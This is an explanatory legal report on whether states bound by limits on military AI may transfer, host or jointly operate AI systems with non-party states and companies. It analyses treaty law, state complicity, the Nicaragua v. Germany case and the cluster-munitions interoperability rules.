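# Sharing military and advanced AI with states and companies outside the rules

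## Who is bound, and which parts of an AI system can be shared

A state that accepts limits on military or advanced AI still has allies, customers and suppliers that have accepted none. Treaty law first, and then national export rules and company policy, determine whether it may sell them an AI system, run one jointly with them or host one of theirs in its data centres. No binding treaty on military AI existed in December 2026. States had the general law of treaties, the law of armed conflict, some political declarations, and talks in Geneva that were scheduled to continue for two more years.

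Military AI covers more than weapons. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) extends the term to intelligence analysis, decision support for commanders and even payroll. Most of the legal argument concerns systems that find a target and attack it without a person approving the strike. Diplomats call these lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The large general-purpose models that companies sell to civilians matter here too, since military customers can use the same models.

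### Parties, signatories and endorsing states

The rules on who owes what come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. A party, in its vocabulary, is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty that is in force for it. Article 26 obliges parties to perform the treaty in good faith. Under article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent, and article 35 adds that a third state takes on an obligation only by accepting it expressly and in writing. (The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, as it happens, but its government treats many of these rules as customary law.)

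Article 34 protects only the state outside the treaty, so a party that has promised not to transfer a weapon to anyone cannot defend a sale by arguing that the buyer is free to own the weapon.

Customary law is the main exception. It grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it, and it binds even states that have signed nothing. Steene and Jenks point out that the basic principles of the law of armed conflict are customary law, so a state outside an AI treaty would still have to distinguish civilians from combatants. Such a state usually also belongs to many other treaties. Türkiye, for example, belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, but not to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions with detailed rules on attacks. At CCW talks in September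 2026, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, its delegate accepted every "must" in the group's text only to the extent of Türkiye's existing obligations and declined to recognise the wording as settled custom. That closes off the only way the text might have come to bind Türkiye without its consent.

Article 18 requires a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. This is much weaker than a duty to comply with every clause. A signatory would probably break article 18 if it shipped its whole stock of a soon-to-be-forbidden weapon to an ally in the week before ratification, but probably not if it delivered a few more units under an old contract. The duty is also easy to end. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013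 and told the UN in July 2019 that it did not intend to become a party.

A state that endorses a political declaration publicly accepts a text that has no legal force, so it breaks no law if it later ignores it. Drafters have to choose their verbs carefully to avoid creating a legal obligation, because the International Court of Justice held in the Nuclear Tests cases of 1974 that a public promise can bind a state that intends to be bound. Political declarations therefore use "should" and "will" where a treaty would use "shall".

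Companies fit none of these descriptions, because treaties are made between states and a company cannot ordinarily join one. Even the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which covers individuals, does not cover corporations. A treaty affects a company through the law of a state with jurisdiction over it, so a party has to turn its promise into a criminal statute, a licence requirement or a term in a procurement contract. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), includes a duty of this kind, under which states must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction". Under the law of state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as its government's mainly when the company exercises governmental authority, or acts on the state's instructions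 or under its direction or control. A company can also sign a voluntary code, which makes it a signatory in a looser sense, since the code is not a treaty.

### What states have agreed on military AI

Three intergovernmental outcomes matter now. The United States led the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which it unveiled in February 2023. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague that month. The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, ended with a document titled *Pathways to Action*; Reuters' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) gives the number of signatures. The parties to the CCW held their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the outcome.

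| Outcome | Legal status | Membership | Transfer or assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Not legally binding | 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, more within days | No mention |
| REAIM *Pathways to Action*, February 2026 | Not legally binding | 35 of 85 attending states at the summit, 45 on a later list; neither the US nor China | No mention, though it encourages "technology cooperation" |
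| CCW Review Conference, November 2026 | Mandate to elaborate an instrument by 2028, legal nature open | The CCW's 128 parties, deciding by consensus | None in the reported mandate; an earlier expert draft had a transfer clause |

The Political Declaration seems to have become inactive. Its endorsers were supposed to meet regularly from early 2024 to compare practice. By February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn were proposing in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that REAIM absorb some of the capacity-building work "previously done" under the declaration. They also described the United States as stepping back from leadership in this field. They report no formal withdrawal, and the declaration has no procedure for one.

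The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy does not cover transfer because endorsing states agree to implement its ten measures only "when developing, deploying, or using" military AI. The measures concern legal review, senior oversight, testing, training of personnel and the ability to switch off a misbehaving system, all within a state's own forces. An endorsing state could sell a well-tested targeting system to an ally that trains nobody to use it and conducts no reviews, and still comply with every measure.

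REAIM lost support as its text became more concrete. About sixty states, including the US, had endorsed the 2024 document. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, and other delegates mentioned tension between the US and Europe. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want restrictions but fear limiting themselves against adversaries. More states endorsed the 2026 declaration later. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, counted 40 endorsers by 26 February, and the Spanish foreign ministry's page for REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. That list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members but not the United States, Poland or the three Baltic states, so some allies that buy and operate equipment together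 have endorsed the declaration and others have not.

REAIM's *Pathways to Action* addresses industry and academia as well as states, which is unusual for an intergovernmental text, although only states are listed as endorsers. The passage most relevant to sharing recommends building capacity in developing countries through regional centres, knowledge hubs and technology cooperation. If anything, this favours sharing, and it sets no condition about which rules the recipient has accepted.

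The Geneva talks came closer to a transfer rule than either declaration did, but then moved away from it. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS contained a sentence under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, storing or passing on any LAWS whose use could not comply with the law of armed conflict. An exception allowed small quantities for training and for developing countermeasures. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urged states to keep the draft's four prohibition paragraphs. The numbering suggests that the transfer sentence was the last of the four.

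On 3 September the chair deleted that last paragraph. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss of the paragraph, which Austria said "contained manufacturing and other issues". Armenia went further and wanted the text to cover the risks of transfer and of diversion, meaning that a weapon ends up with someone other than its intended recipient. The chair left the subject for possible future negotiations. The group adopted its report by consensus the next day, and the paragraph does not seem to have been restored. In the following week's session, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting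 Parties*, Austria was still complaining that important paragraphs had been deleted.

The clause was narrow in any case. It covered only weapons that no one could use lawfully, so a state could still have supplied a careless army with a system that is lawful when used carefully.

The Review Conference in November then gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules and the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The conference president said some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will recommend a legal form in 2028. According to Anews, the mandate covers how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, alongside "other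 possible measures". That wording allows a transfer clause but doesn't require one.

A binding protocol on autonomous weapons would still leave some states outside the rules. States join each CCW protocol separately, so even a CCW party could stay out of this one, and most of the large producers have shown little interest in joining.

### The parts of an AI system

An AI system is easier to share in parts than a missile is. Suppose an ally wants software that recognises armoured vehicles in drone footage. A supplier could help in at least six ways, which differ in what it gives up and what it can take back.

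The most generous way to share a model would be to hand over its weights, the numbers it learned in training. At two bytes per weight, a model with seven billion weights is a 14-gigabyte file, which fits on a phone. With that file and suitable chips, an ally can run the model, copy it, retrain it on other targets and remove any built-in refusals. The supplier has no reliable technical way to recall a copy.

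Alternatively, the supplier keeps the file and offers access. The ally sends video frames to the supplier's server and receives labels and coordinates in return. The supplier can log the requests, refuse some of them and cut the ally off overnight. But this control also makes the supplier more involved, because its machines contribute to each use for as long as the service runs. Access also needs a data link, which an enemy can jam, so it suits a headquarters better than a drone in flight.

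An ally with its own model may lack only computing power. It can rent processors in someone else's data centre, which US export rules treat separately from chip sales. The data centre's owner knows how much computing power the customer uses but often knows little about what the customer is running.

Training data can matter more than the other parts of an AI system. Designs for image-recognition models are public, but thousands of labelled images of the right vehicles, in the right weather and from the right angle, are hard to collect. Like weights, data cannot be taken back once shared. A model's answers can also serve as training data. A customer with ordinary access can collect enough of them to train a similar model of its own, a technique known as distillation.

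A supplier keeps sending new weights, new target types and corrected settings after delivering a system, because a model trained on last year's vehicles will miss this year's camouflage. Each update is a new act of supply and may come years after the sale, when one of the two states may have joined a treaty. An update can also change what kind of weapon the system is, for example by removing a software step that requires human approval.

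The sixth possibility, which looks most like a traditional arms sale, is to transfer a weapon with the model built in, such as an attack drone that carries its own processor. Customs officers can count these weapons. The model's weights travel inside, but the supplier may encrypt them and keep the key, in which case the ally cannot operate the weapon alone. The supplier may therefore retain custody, the physical or cryptographic possession that determines who can make a system work, even after the hardware leaves.

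Governments already treat some of these parts separately. In the September 2026 statement, Türkiye's delegate also said for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets.

In the 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target. Weights, a data set or an hour of computing hardly fit that description on their own. On a natural reading, the deleted clause would have covered the assembled weapon but not the other five ways of helping. In September the chair also recorded an understanding that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended it for. A drone that ships with its approval step switched on, but can work without it, might count as autonomous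 on that test, though the chair did not discuss such a case.

### An example treaty

An invented treaty makes it possible to test these relations one at a time. It has three lines:

1. No party shall use an AI system that selects and attacks people without human approval.
2. No party shall transfer such a system to anyone.
3. No party shall assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty forbids its parties.

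The ban on use is close to the ICRC's proposal that a real instrument prohibit developing and using autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence. The ICRC argues for this partly because armed groups and criminals may acquire such weapons, but its proposed wording covers only development and use. The example treaty adds the two lines about other people.

In this example, Pelland is a party to the agreement. Its military ally, Nerland, has not joined and does not intend to. Sarn, a company headquartered in Pelland, makes targeting software, runs its own data centres and sells to both governments.

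Under article 34, Nerland may use the forbidden system against people without breaching the treaty, although the law of armed conflict still applies to every strike. Under article 26, Pelland may not use the system, give it to Nerland or help Nerland use it. If Pelland had signed the treaty but not ratified it, article 18 would restrict it much less. The treaty does not bind Sarn directly, so what Sarn may do depends on the law that Pelland passes to control it.

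Now suppose that Pelland's law covers only exports from its own territory, and that a subsidiary of Sarn in Nerland trains the model there with local staff, data and chips. Nerland is free to use the result. Sarn has broken no law, and Pelland has transferred nothing. One could argue that Pelland assisted, but the charge is weak if its government neither knew about the training nor contributed to it. The weapon still exists. Conduct like this, which defeats a rule's purpose without breaching an obligation of anyone involved, is a compliance gap.

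## When helping a state outside a treaty is itself a breach

Suppose Pelland's government knows exactly what Nerland is building and helps anyway. International law has a general rule about complicity between states, but that rule does not by itself cover help with something that only the treaty forbids.

Under article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that aids or assists another in an internationally wrongful act is responsible for doing so if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state had committed it. The International Law Commission (2007), a UN body of jurists, adopted the articles in 2001 along with a commentary. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice accepted in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, that article 16 reflects customary law.

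### What article 16 requires

Almost anything useful can count as aid. The International Law Commission gives the examples of providing an essential facility, financing the activity and helping to abduct someone abroad. The help need not be essential as long as it "contributed significantly" to the act. States have been accused of aiding unlawful acts through help that fell far short of supplying weapons. Moynihan (2016), in a paper for Chatham House, mentions governments that let coalition forces cross their airspace or territory to invade Iraq in 2003, and those that assisted American renditions and drone strikes. A model that selects the people a weapon then attacks would easily count as a significant contribution.

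The knowledge requirement is harder, since the helping state must know the facts that make the recipient's act wrongful. The International Law Commission reasons that a state that gives money or equipment should not have to bear the risk that the recipient diverts it. But the commentary also requires that the organ giving the aid intended to facilitate the wrongful conduct, a condition missing from the article itself. A few pages earlier, the same commentary describes the articles as neutral on wrongful intent.

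The difference matters greatly to arms suppliers, who seldom want their customers to commit crimes. A government might keep sending bombs to an ally that it knows will drop them on hospitals, regretting this but wanting only to keep the alliance. Under the wording of article 16 it is responsible, but under the commentary it can at least argue that it isn't. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023), an academic text without official standing, would lower the knowledge requirement to whether a state "knew or should have known" the circumstances, which would also cover a government that deliberately avoided finding out.

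The recipient must actually commit a wrongful act, so helping with an attack that never takes place does not count. With AI, it may be unclear whether there was such an act. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that state responsibility must rest on human conduct, and that an operator who nominally supervises a system too fast to check may contribute no such conduct. One then has to look for earlier conduct, such as a decision to deploy the system without verifying its reliability. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that military AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility, since a commander still authorises the weapon's use. In her view, the real uncertainty is an older one about how the law of war treats mistakes.

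That uncertainty matters to a supplier because if Nerland's system kills civilians through an error nobody could reasonably have foreseen, Nerland may have committed no wrongful act, in which case Pelland cannot be complicit in one.

The last condition is that the helper must be bound by the same obligation as the state it helps. If Nerland, which has not joined the treaty, helped Pelland to cheat on it, only Pelland would be in breach. The International Law Commission bases this condition on articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention.

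### Why the rule does not reach help to a non-party

Now turn the case round, so that the party is the helper and the non-party is the one using the weapon. The argument has four steps:

1. The treaty obliges only the states that have consented to it, and Nerland has not.
2. When Nerland uses a system that attacks people without human approval, it therefore commits no wrongful act, unless some rule outside the treaty forbids that use.
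3. Article 16 makes a state responsible only for helping with an act that is wrongful for the state that commits it.
4. So article 16 does not cover Pelland's help, however much Pelland knew and whatever it intended.

One sentence in the International Law Commission's commentary seems to contradict this: "a State cannot do by another what it cannot do by itself". But the sentence is about obligations that bind both states. The neighbouring articles don't help either. Article 17 makes a state responsible for directing and controlling another's wrongful act, and article 18 for coercing another state into one. Both assume that the act is wrongful for the state that carries it out, or would be if nobody had forced it. Pelland could therefore direct Nerland's use of the forbidden system from start to finish without triggering article 17. (If Pelland had so much control that Nerland's crews were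 in effect its own, the use would count as Pelland's, and the treaty's first line would apply.)

If a treaty does not expressly forbid helping other states do what it bans, the duty of good faith is a weak basis for finding a breach. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform their treaties in good faith, and one can reasonably argue that a party violates the spirit of its promise when it equips another state to do what it has itself renounced. But governments have known for decades how to write a rule against such help, so its absence suggests that they did not mean to forbid it.

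Some treaties contain an assistance clause. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a party must never "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to engage in an activity "prohibited to a State Party". Because of the final words, the recipient's act is judged by the helper's obligations, even if the recipient itself is free to act as it likes, so step 3 of the argument no longer holds. "Anyone" also includes companies and armed groups. The Convention on Cluster Munitions contains almost the same clause, with an exception for joint operations. An assistance clause also covers encouragement, whereas under general law, according to the International Law Commission, a state that merely incites another is not usually responsible unless it also gives concrete support or directs the act.

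### Rules that bind the recipient anyway

Step 2 left room for rules outside the treaty, the most important of which are the customary rules of armed conflict. The International Law Commission notes in its commentary on self-defence that these apply equally to all parties to an international armed conflict, and that self-defence does not excuse a state from them. If Nerland sends its system against civilians, or into a town where the system cannot tell civilians from fighters, Nerland acts wrongfully. Pelland would too if it did the same, so article 16 can apply even if the treaty has no assistance clause.

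This only covers strikes that the law of war already forbids. A system that accurately attacks enemy soldiers without anyone approving each strike probably breaks no customary rule. If it did, the ICRC would have little need to campaign for a new ban on autonomous weapons that target people. So customary law may make Pelland responsible for some of the deaths that Nerland's system causes, but not for the lack of human approval, which the treaty was meant to prevent.

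A second rule may require more of Pelland. Article 1 is the same in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, so it is usually called common article 1. In it, the parties, which now include every state, undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions in all circumstances. Everyone agrees that a government must make its own forces comply. The disagreement is over whether it also has duties when other states break the rules.

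The ICRC's 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention reads common article 1 as imposing two duties concerning violations by others. The first is to refrain from encouraging or assisting them. The threshold for breach is lower than under article 16, because a state that provides support knowing that the recipient will use it for violations breaches common article 1 whatever it intends. For arms transfers, even an expectation based on the recipient's past conduct is enough. The second duty is to do what one reasonably can to prevent and stop violations, and it increases with a state's influence. If this is right, a supplier that can switch off an ally's targeting service overnight must do more to prevent violations than one that sold a file two years ago.

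Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that the United States did not share this expansive reading, although it promoted good conduct among its partners as a matter of policy. Frits Kalshoven, a Dutch scholar of the law of war, studied the records of the 1949 conference and concluded in a 1999 article that the drafters were thinking mainly of a government's duty to secure compliance by its own population, including in a civil war. In 2020, Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts also rejected a broad duty towards other states. The critics have a fair point about the drafting. If every state had been promising to police every war, one would expect somebody in 1949 to have objected to such an enormous commitment.

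The International Court of Justice has mostly sided with the ICRC, with little explanation. In 1986 it held that the United States must not encourage the Contras, the rebels it backed in Nicaragua, to violate the Conventions. In its 2004 opinion on the wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, it went further, saying that every party to the Conventions must ensure that others comply, whether or not it is involved in the conflict. Judge Kooijmans complained in a separate opinion that the Court gave no grounds for this.

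Selling a targeting model to an army that the supplier knows is shooting civilians falls under the duty not to assist, which has the older and better support. For a supplier, the disagreement is about whether Pelland would also have to put pressure on Nerland over violations to which Pelland contributed nothing.

The Genocide Convention separately obliges its parties to prevent genocide, and that duty has recently become easier to breach. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), decided on 19 November, the International Court of Justice found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. The Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports that the Court also found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide by individuals acting alongside its forces. The majority added that a state can be responsible for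 failing to prevent genocide even without a finding that genocide took place. N1's *Presuda ICY-a o obvezi sprječavanja genocida drastično mijenja međunarodno pravo*, a Croatian report based on the Guardian's coverage, describes this as a conscious departure from the Court's earlier case law.

Eirik Bjorge of the University of Bristol told the newspaper that the point applies to third states such as the United Kingdom, and Tom Dannenbaum of Stanford told it that a state could now be responsible for doing nothing about a serious risk. These are scholars' readings of a judgment that binds only The Gambia and Myanmar, and Myanmar was not a foreign supplier. Still, if they are right, a state that supplies targeting software to an army at serious risk of committing genocide could be in breach even if the genocide never happens, which is not possible under article 16.

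### Nicaragua v. Germany

A case about arms exports to Israel could settle some of this. In March 2024 Nicaragua sued Germany, accusing it of facilitating genocide in Gaza and breaking the law of armed conflict through support that included tank shells, drones and ammunition for warships. Nicaragua asked the Court to halt the exports while the case was pending. Germany answered that only a small part of its licences for military exports to Israel involved weapons, and the Court refused the request in April 2024, as JNS's *International Court of Justice to hear Germany’s challenge* recounts.

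In its order refusing the request, the Court repeated the 2004 reading of common article 1 and thought it "particularly important" to remind all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to parties to a conflict, so as to avoid the risk of violations. It said these obligations applied to Germany's supply of arms to Israel. This is the closest the Court has come to saying that common article 1 regulates arms sales, but an interim order does not decide whether Germany breached any obligation.

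The Court may never rule on the merits of Nicaragua's case against Germany. *Schrödinger's Breach* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that Germany filed preliminary objections in October 2025, which suspended the arguments on the merits, and that the hearings on those objections ended on 10 September 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Germany challenges ICJ jurisdiction in Nicaragua genocide case*, Germany's lawyers argued that there was no legal dispute between the two states when Nicaragua sued, and that the claims under the Geneva Conventions fall outside the Court's jurisdiction. They also argued that the judges would first have to decide whether Israel had acted lawfully, which they cannot do without Israel's consent.

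This last objection is known as the Monetary Gold principle, after a 1954 case, and the International Law Commission anticipated it. Complicity depends on another state's wrongful act, and that state is often not a party to the case. The Commission's commentary answers that the principle only limits what a court may hear, so the helper is still responsible and other states may still protest. This is true, but without a court the helper usually decides for itself whether it broke the law.

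Nicaragua replied that Germany should have been aware of a serious risk of genocide and taken all reasonable measures to prevent it, according to Arab News' *Nicaragua says Germany violates law in Gaza genocide case*. The Myanmar judgment may help Nicaragua. Dannenbaum reads it as allowing the Court to rule on a failure to prevent genocide without deciding whether genocide occurred, which would weaken the objection about Israel's absence. It helps much less with the claims under the Geneva Conventions, which still depend on what Israel did. In late November, N1 still described Germany as defending the case, and there was no sign of a ruling on the objections.

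On 8 August 2025, Germany stopped approving licences for weapons that Israel could use in Gaza, but it resumed in November. In the first half of 2026, it licensed €800 million of military equipment for Israel, according to Der Spiegel figures repeated by Yeni Şafak.

### What the supplier of a general-purpose model knows

Nicaragua's case concerns shells and drones, whose purpose is obvious, but the same general-purpose image model could count lorries for a supply office, sort the wounded in a field hospital or find people to attack. At delivery, the supplier knows only who the customer is and what the customer has chosen to say. Even an honest account of the intended use can become outdated. Boutin points out that data an AI system collects only for surveillance may later be used in targeting.

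The example treaty makes this worse, because compliance depends on whether a person approves each strike. That approval is usually a step in the software around the model, which the customer may have written itself, and it depends on orders from the customer's officers. Pelland could test the model for a year and not learn whether anyone approves the strikes. A specialised model reveals somewhat more. If Nerland asks for one that is trained to recognise people carrying rifles and is small enough to run on an attack drone with no data link, Pelland can guess that nobody will check the images before a strike.

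A state that supplies general-purpose AI will often know too little at delivery to be responsible under article 16. The International Law Commission makes no comparison to software, but its remark about diverted aid fits well. It says that a state giving material or financial help does not normally assume the risk of what the recipient does with it.

What the supplier learns later depends on how it supplied the model. Suppose Nerland sends its drone footage to a server in Pelland. The server logs record when each answer was sent and when the drone reported firing. If the two are half a second apart, hundreds of times a day, no officer is approving the shots. Support staff may learn the same thing from a single email in which Nerland's engineers ask how to remove a confirmation screen that slows them down. A customer that wants an update also has to describe what is wrong with the current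 version, which usually means describing how it uses the model.

If Pelland handed over the weights instead, there are no logs, and Pelland may know no more than it did on the day of delivery until Nerland asks for something.

Article 16 does not say when the helper must have the knowledge, but the natural moment is when it gives the help. Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty, by contrast, explicitly refers to what a state knows when it authorises a transfer. Delivering a crate of rifles is a single act of help, but AI suppliers keep helping through updates, repairs and server time, and they know more each time. Their later support can therefore be a breach even if the original delivery was not.

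The International Law Commission asks whether the state organ that gave the aid knew the circumstances. If the logs belong to Sarn, an ordinary private company, what its engineers see in them does not by itself count as the government's knowledge. Even inside the government, the technicians who read fault reports may work for a different agency from the officials who approve the next delivery.

Under a strict knowledge test, a supplier can reduce its legal exposure by keeping no logs, asking no questions and handing over the weights, although these choices leave it least able to stop misuse. The "should have known" standard of the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* would remove much of this incentive if courts adopted it. The ICRC's reading of common article 1 would too, because it takes into account what the supplier has reason to expect from past conduct.

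Boutin would address part of the problem by applying the duty earlier. Under what she calls compliance by design, a state incurs responsibility as soon as it fails to ensure that the people developing or procuring a military AI system build its international obligations into it. Pelland would then have to ask, while building the model, whether it could require a confirmation for every target, instead of waiting to see what appears in the logs. But this is a proposed reading of existing duties, and it works best for systems that a government develops for a military purpose. It is hard to see what it would require for a general-purpose model designed for office work.

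### The test case

Pelland's defence ministry supplies Nerland with the weights of a target-recognition model and promises two years of updates. The software prompts an officer to confirm every target. Eight months later, Nerland switches the confirmation off. If we assume that a model alone is not yet "such a system", the treaty's second line, on transfer, does not apply. Whether Pelland is in breach then depends on whether the treaty contains the third line, its assistance clause.

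| Nerland's strikes | Pelland's government | Without the assistance clause | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved, but lawful under the law of armed conflict | Knew the plan before delivery | No breach | Breach |
| The same | Learned of it later and stopped the updates | No breach | Probably no breach |
| The same | Learned of it later and sent another update | No breach | Breach, from that update on |
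| Unapproved, and unlawfully directed at civilians | Learned of it later and sent another update | Probably a breach of common article 1; of article 16 too, unless intent is required and missing | The same, plus a breach of the treaty |

The third column assumes that no rule outside the treaty requires human approval. The fourth depends on a judgement about what "assist" means, because the clause does not specify what Pelland must know or intend. Read strictly, the clause would put Pelland in breach even for help it gave innocently, and few governments would accept that. But if the clause required Pelland to want the unapproved strikes, it would forbid almost nothing, since Pelland could always say that it wanted the sale or the alliance. The most sensible reading seems to be that the clause requires knowledge. A well-drafted treaty would state this and specify whether deliberate ignorance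 counts as knowledge.

Now that Pelland knows what Nerland is doing, it has to stop sending updates. It probably doesn't have to undo the original delivery, which it couldn't do anyway. If Pelland had kept the model on its own server and only answered requests, every answer it gave after learning what Nerland was doing would be new assistance, so it would have to cut Nerland off.

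## Operating a shared system with a non-party military

Pelland can cut off a customer more easily than an ally. If its troops and Nerland's serve under one headquarters, they share fuel, maps, radio networks and software. Nearly all of this helps Nerland's forces to fight, but very little of it helps with the forbidden weapon in particular. A state that has promised never to assist anyone with the weapon must be able to separate that kind of help from general help, or it can't fight alongside a non-party.

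The fullest attempt to set rules for operating with a non-party military is the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in Dublin in May 2008. Cluster munitions are bombs, shells and rockets that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area, where many fail to go off and later kill civilians. Several NATO governments wanted to join the convention but expected to keep fighting alongside the United States, which had used the weapon in several wars and was not going to join.

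### The assistance clause and the interoperability clause

The assistance clause, article 1(1)(c) of the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2010), commits each party "never under any circumstances" to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the convention forbids its parties to do.

*Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (Corsi and Rogers, 2008), a memorandum that two Harvard law students wrote for the Dublin delegates, describes two proposals to weaken the assistance clause at a negotiating conference in Wellington that February. The United Kingdom wanted to delete the clause. Japan wanted to limit it to help with developing, producing or obtaining cluster munitions, which would have left parties free to help an ally use them. Eight states supported Japan, including Australia, France, Germany and the UK. Neither proposal succeeded,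 and the final text has the full assistance clause and a four-paragraph interoperability clause, article 21.

Paragraph 1 requires each party to encourage non-parties to join. Paragraph 2 requires each party to tell the non-parties it operates with about its obligations, promote the convention's norms and make its "best efforts" to discourage them from using cluster munitions. This is a duty to try, so a party doesn't breach it merely because its ally ignores the advice. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the ban, wants parties to notify allies at both the political and the military level, and to repeat the message during planning and during the operation. An ally that knows about the obligation is less likely to propose a plan that its partner must refuse. It is hard to see from outside what parties actually tell their allies. In June 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether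 the UK had formally made such representations to its closest allies. The minister answered "Absolutely" but did not name an ally the government had approached, according to *Cluster Munitions Convention* (2025) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

Paragraph 3 permits parties and their military personnel to cooperate and operate with non-parties that might do what the convention forbids. This permission applies "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", but any such cooperation or operation must be in accordance with international law.

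Paragraph 4 then lists what this permission does not authorise a party to do:

1. develop, produce or otherwise acquire cluster munitions;
2. itself stockpile or transfer them;
3. itself use them;
4. expressly request their use where the choice of munitions is within its exclusive control.

The last item applies only when a party expressly requests cluster munitions and has exclusive control over the choice of munitions. Both conditions are narrow. Suppose a party's infantry comes under fire and calls on an ally's artillery. If the infantry asks only for fire and the gunners pick the shells, nobody has expressly requested cluster munitions. If the infantry asks for cluster shells but the gunners may load something else, the request is express but the party doesn't have exclusive control. Few armies give a partner exclusive control over what their guns fire.

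Article 19 forbids reservations, which are statements a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude part of it. A government that wants more freedom in coalitions therefore has to justify it under the existing text.

### Does assistance stay banned in joint operations?

On the strict reading, which Human Rights Watch defends, paragraph 3 of article 21 only confirms that taking part in a joint operation is not in itself assistance. Everything article 1 forbids stays forbidden during the operation. Human Rights Watch relies on the words "never under any circumstances" and on the preamble's aim of ending the suffering from cluster munitions for all time. It adds that article 21 would contradict itself if it required a party to discourage its ally from using cluster munitions but also allowed the party to help. It therefore treats the prohibited acts listed in paragraph 4 as examples. If the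 list were complete, a party that did not fire the munitions itself could still plan the attack with its ally, refuel the vehicles carrying them and identify the targets.

Norway, Iceland, Ecuador and Lebanon have said that article 21 does not suspend the ban on assistance, and Mexico and Zambia have taken similar positions. The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, told the convention's parties in September 2024 that a majority of parties and signatories appeared to agree. But its claim also covered the transit of munitions and investment in their producers, so it is unclear how many states have taken a position on joint operations alone.

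The UK, Canada and Australia take the permissive reading, under which paragraph 3 lifts the ban on assistance for joint operations, apart from the acts in paragraph 4. The word "notwithstanding" supports them, because paragraph 3 would be unnecessary if joining an operation never counted as assistance. Paragraph 4 supports them too, because it uses the word "itself" twice and forbids only some requests. The drafters could easily have added assistance to that list if they had wanted all of it to stay banned. In the 2025 debate, a peer asked whether the government was certain that Human Rights Watch was wrong, and the minister replied that he was satisfied. He added that British forces had fought alongside all their allies, whether or not those allies had joined the convention.

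The drafting history doesn't settle the question. The states that wanted to weaken article 1 failed, which favours the strict reading, but they then secured article 21. *Interoperability and National Legislation*, an ICRC paper from September 2012, acknowledges that a limited number of states considered this clarification critical to their joining.

The permissive reading fits the wording of paragraphs 3 and 4 better, but it is hard to reconcile with paragraph 2. The word "notwithstanding" sets aside article 1 but not the separate duty in paragraph 2 to discourage the ally from using cluster munitions. A party that helps to plan a particular cluster strike can hardly claim to be making its best efforts to prevent it. So even on the permissive reading, deliberate help with a known strike probably breaches the convention, though not the provision Human Rights Watch relies on. This is close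 to the view of the ICRC, which insists on reading article 21 as a whole.

### How national laws draw the line

Soldiers are more likely to consult their own country's criminal law than article 21. Most of these laws copy the prohibitions and protect people who serve in coalitions, but the protection varies widely.

The UK's Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010 gives defendants a defence for conduct during military cooperation or operations with non-parties. Australia's 2012 amendment to its Criminal Code exempts acts in such operations, with exceptions that closely follow paragraph 4. Canada's Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act of 2014 is the most explicit of the three. It lets Canadian personnel direct or authorise an activity that could involve an ally's use of cluster munitions, and expressly request that use if the choice of munitions is not exclusively Canada's. They may also possess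 or transport the munitions while on exchange with the ally's forces.

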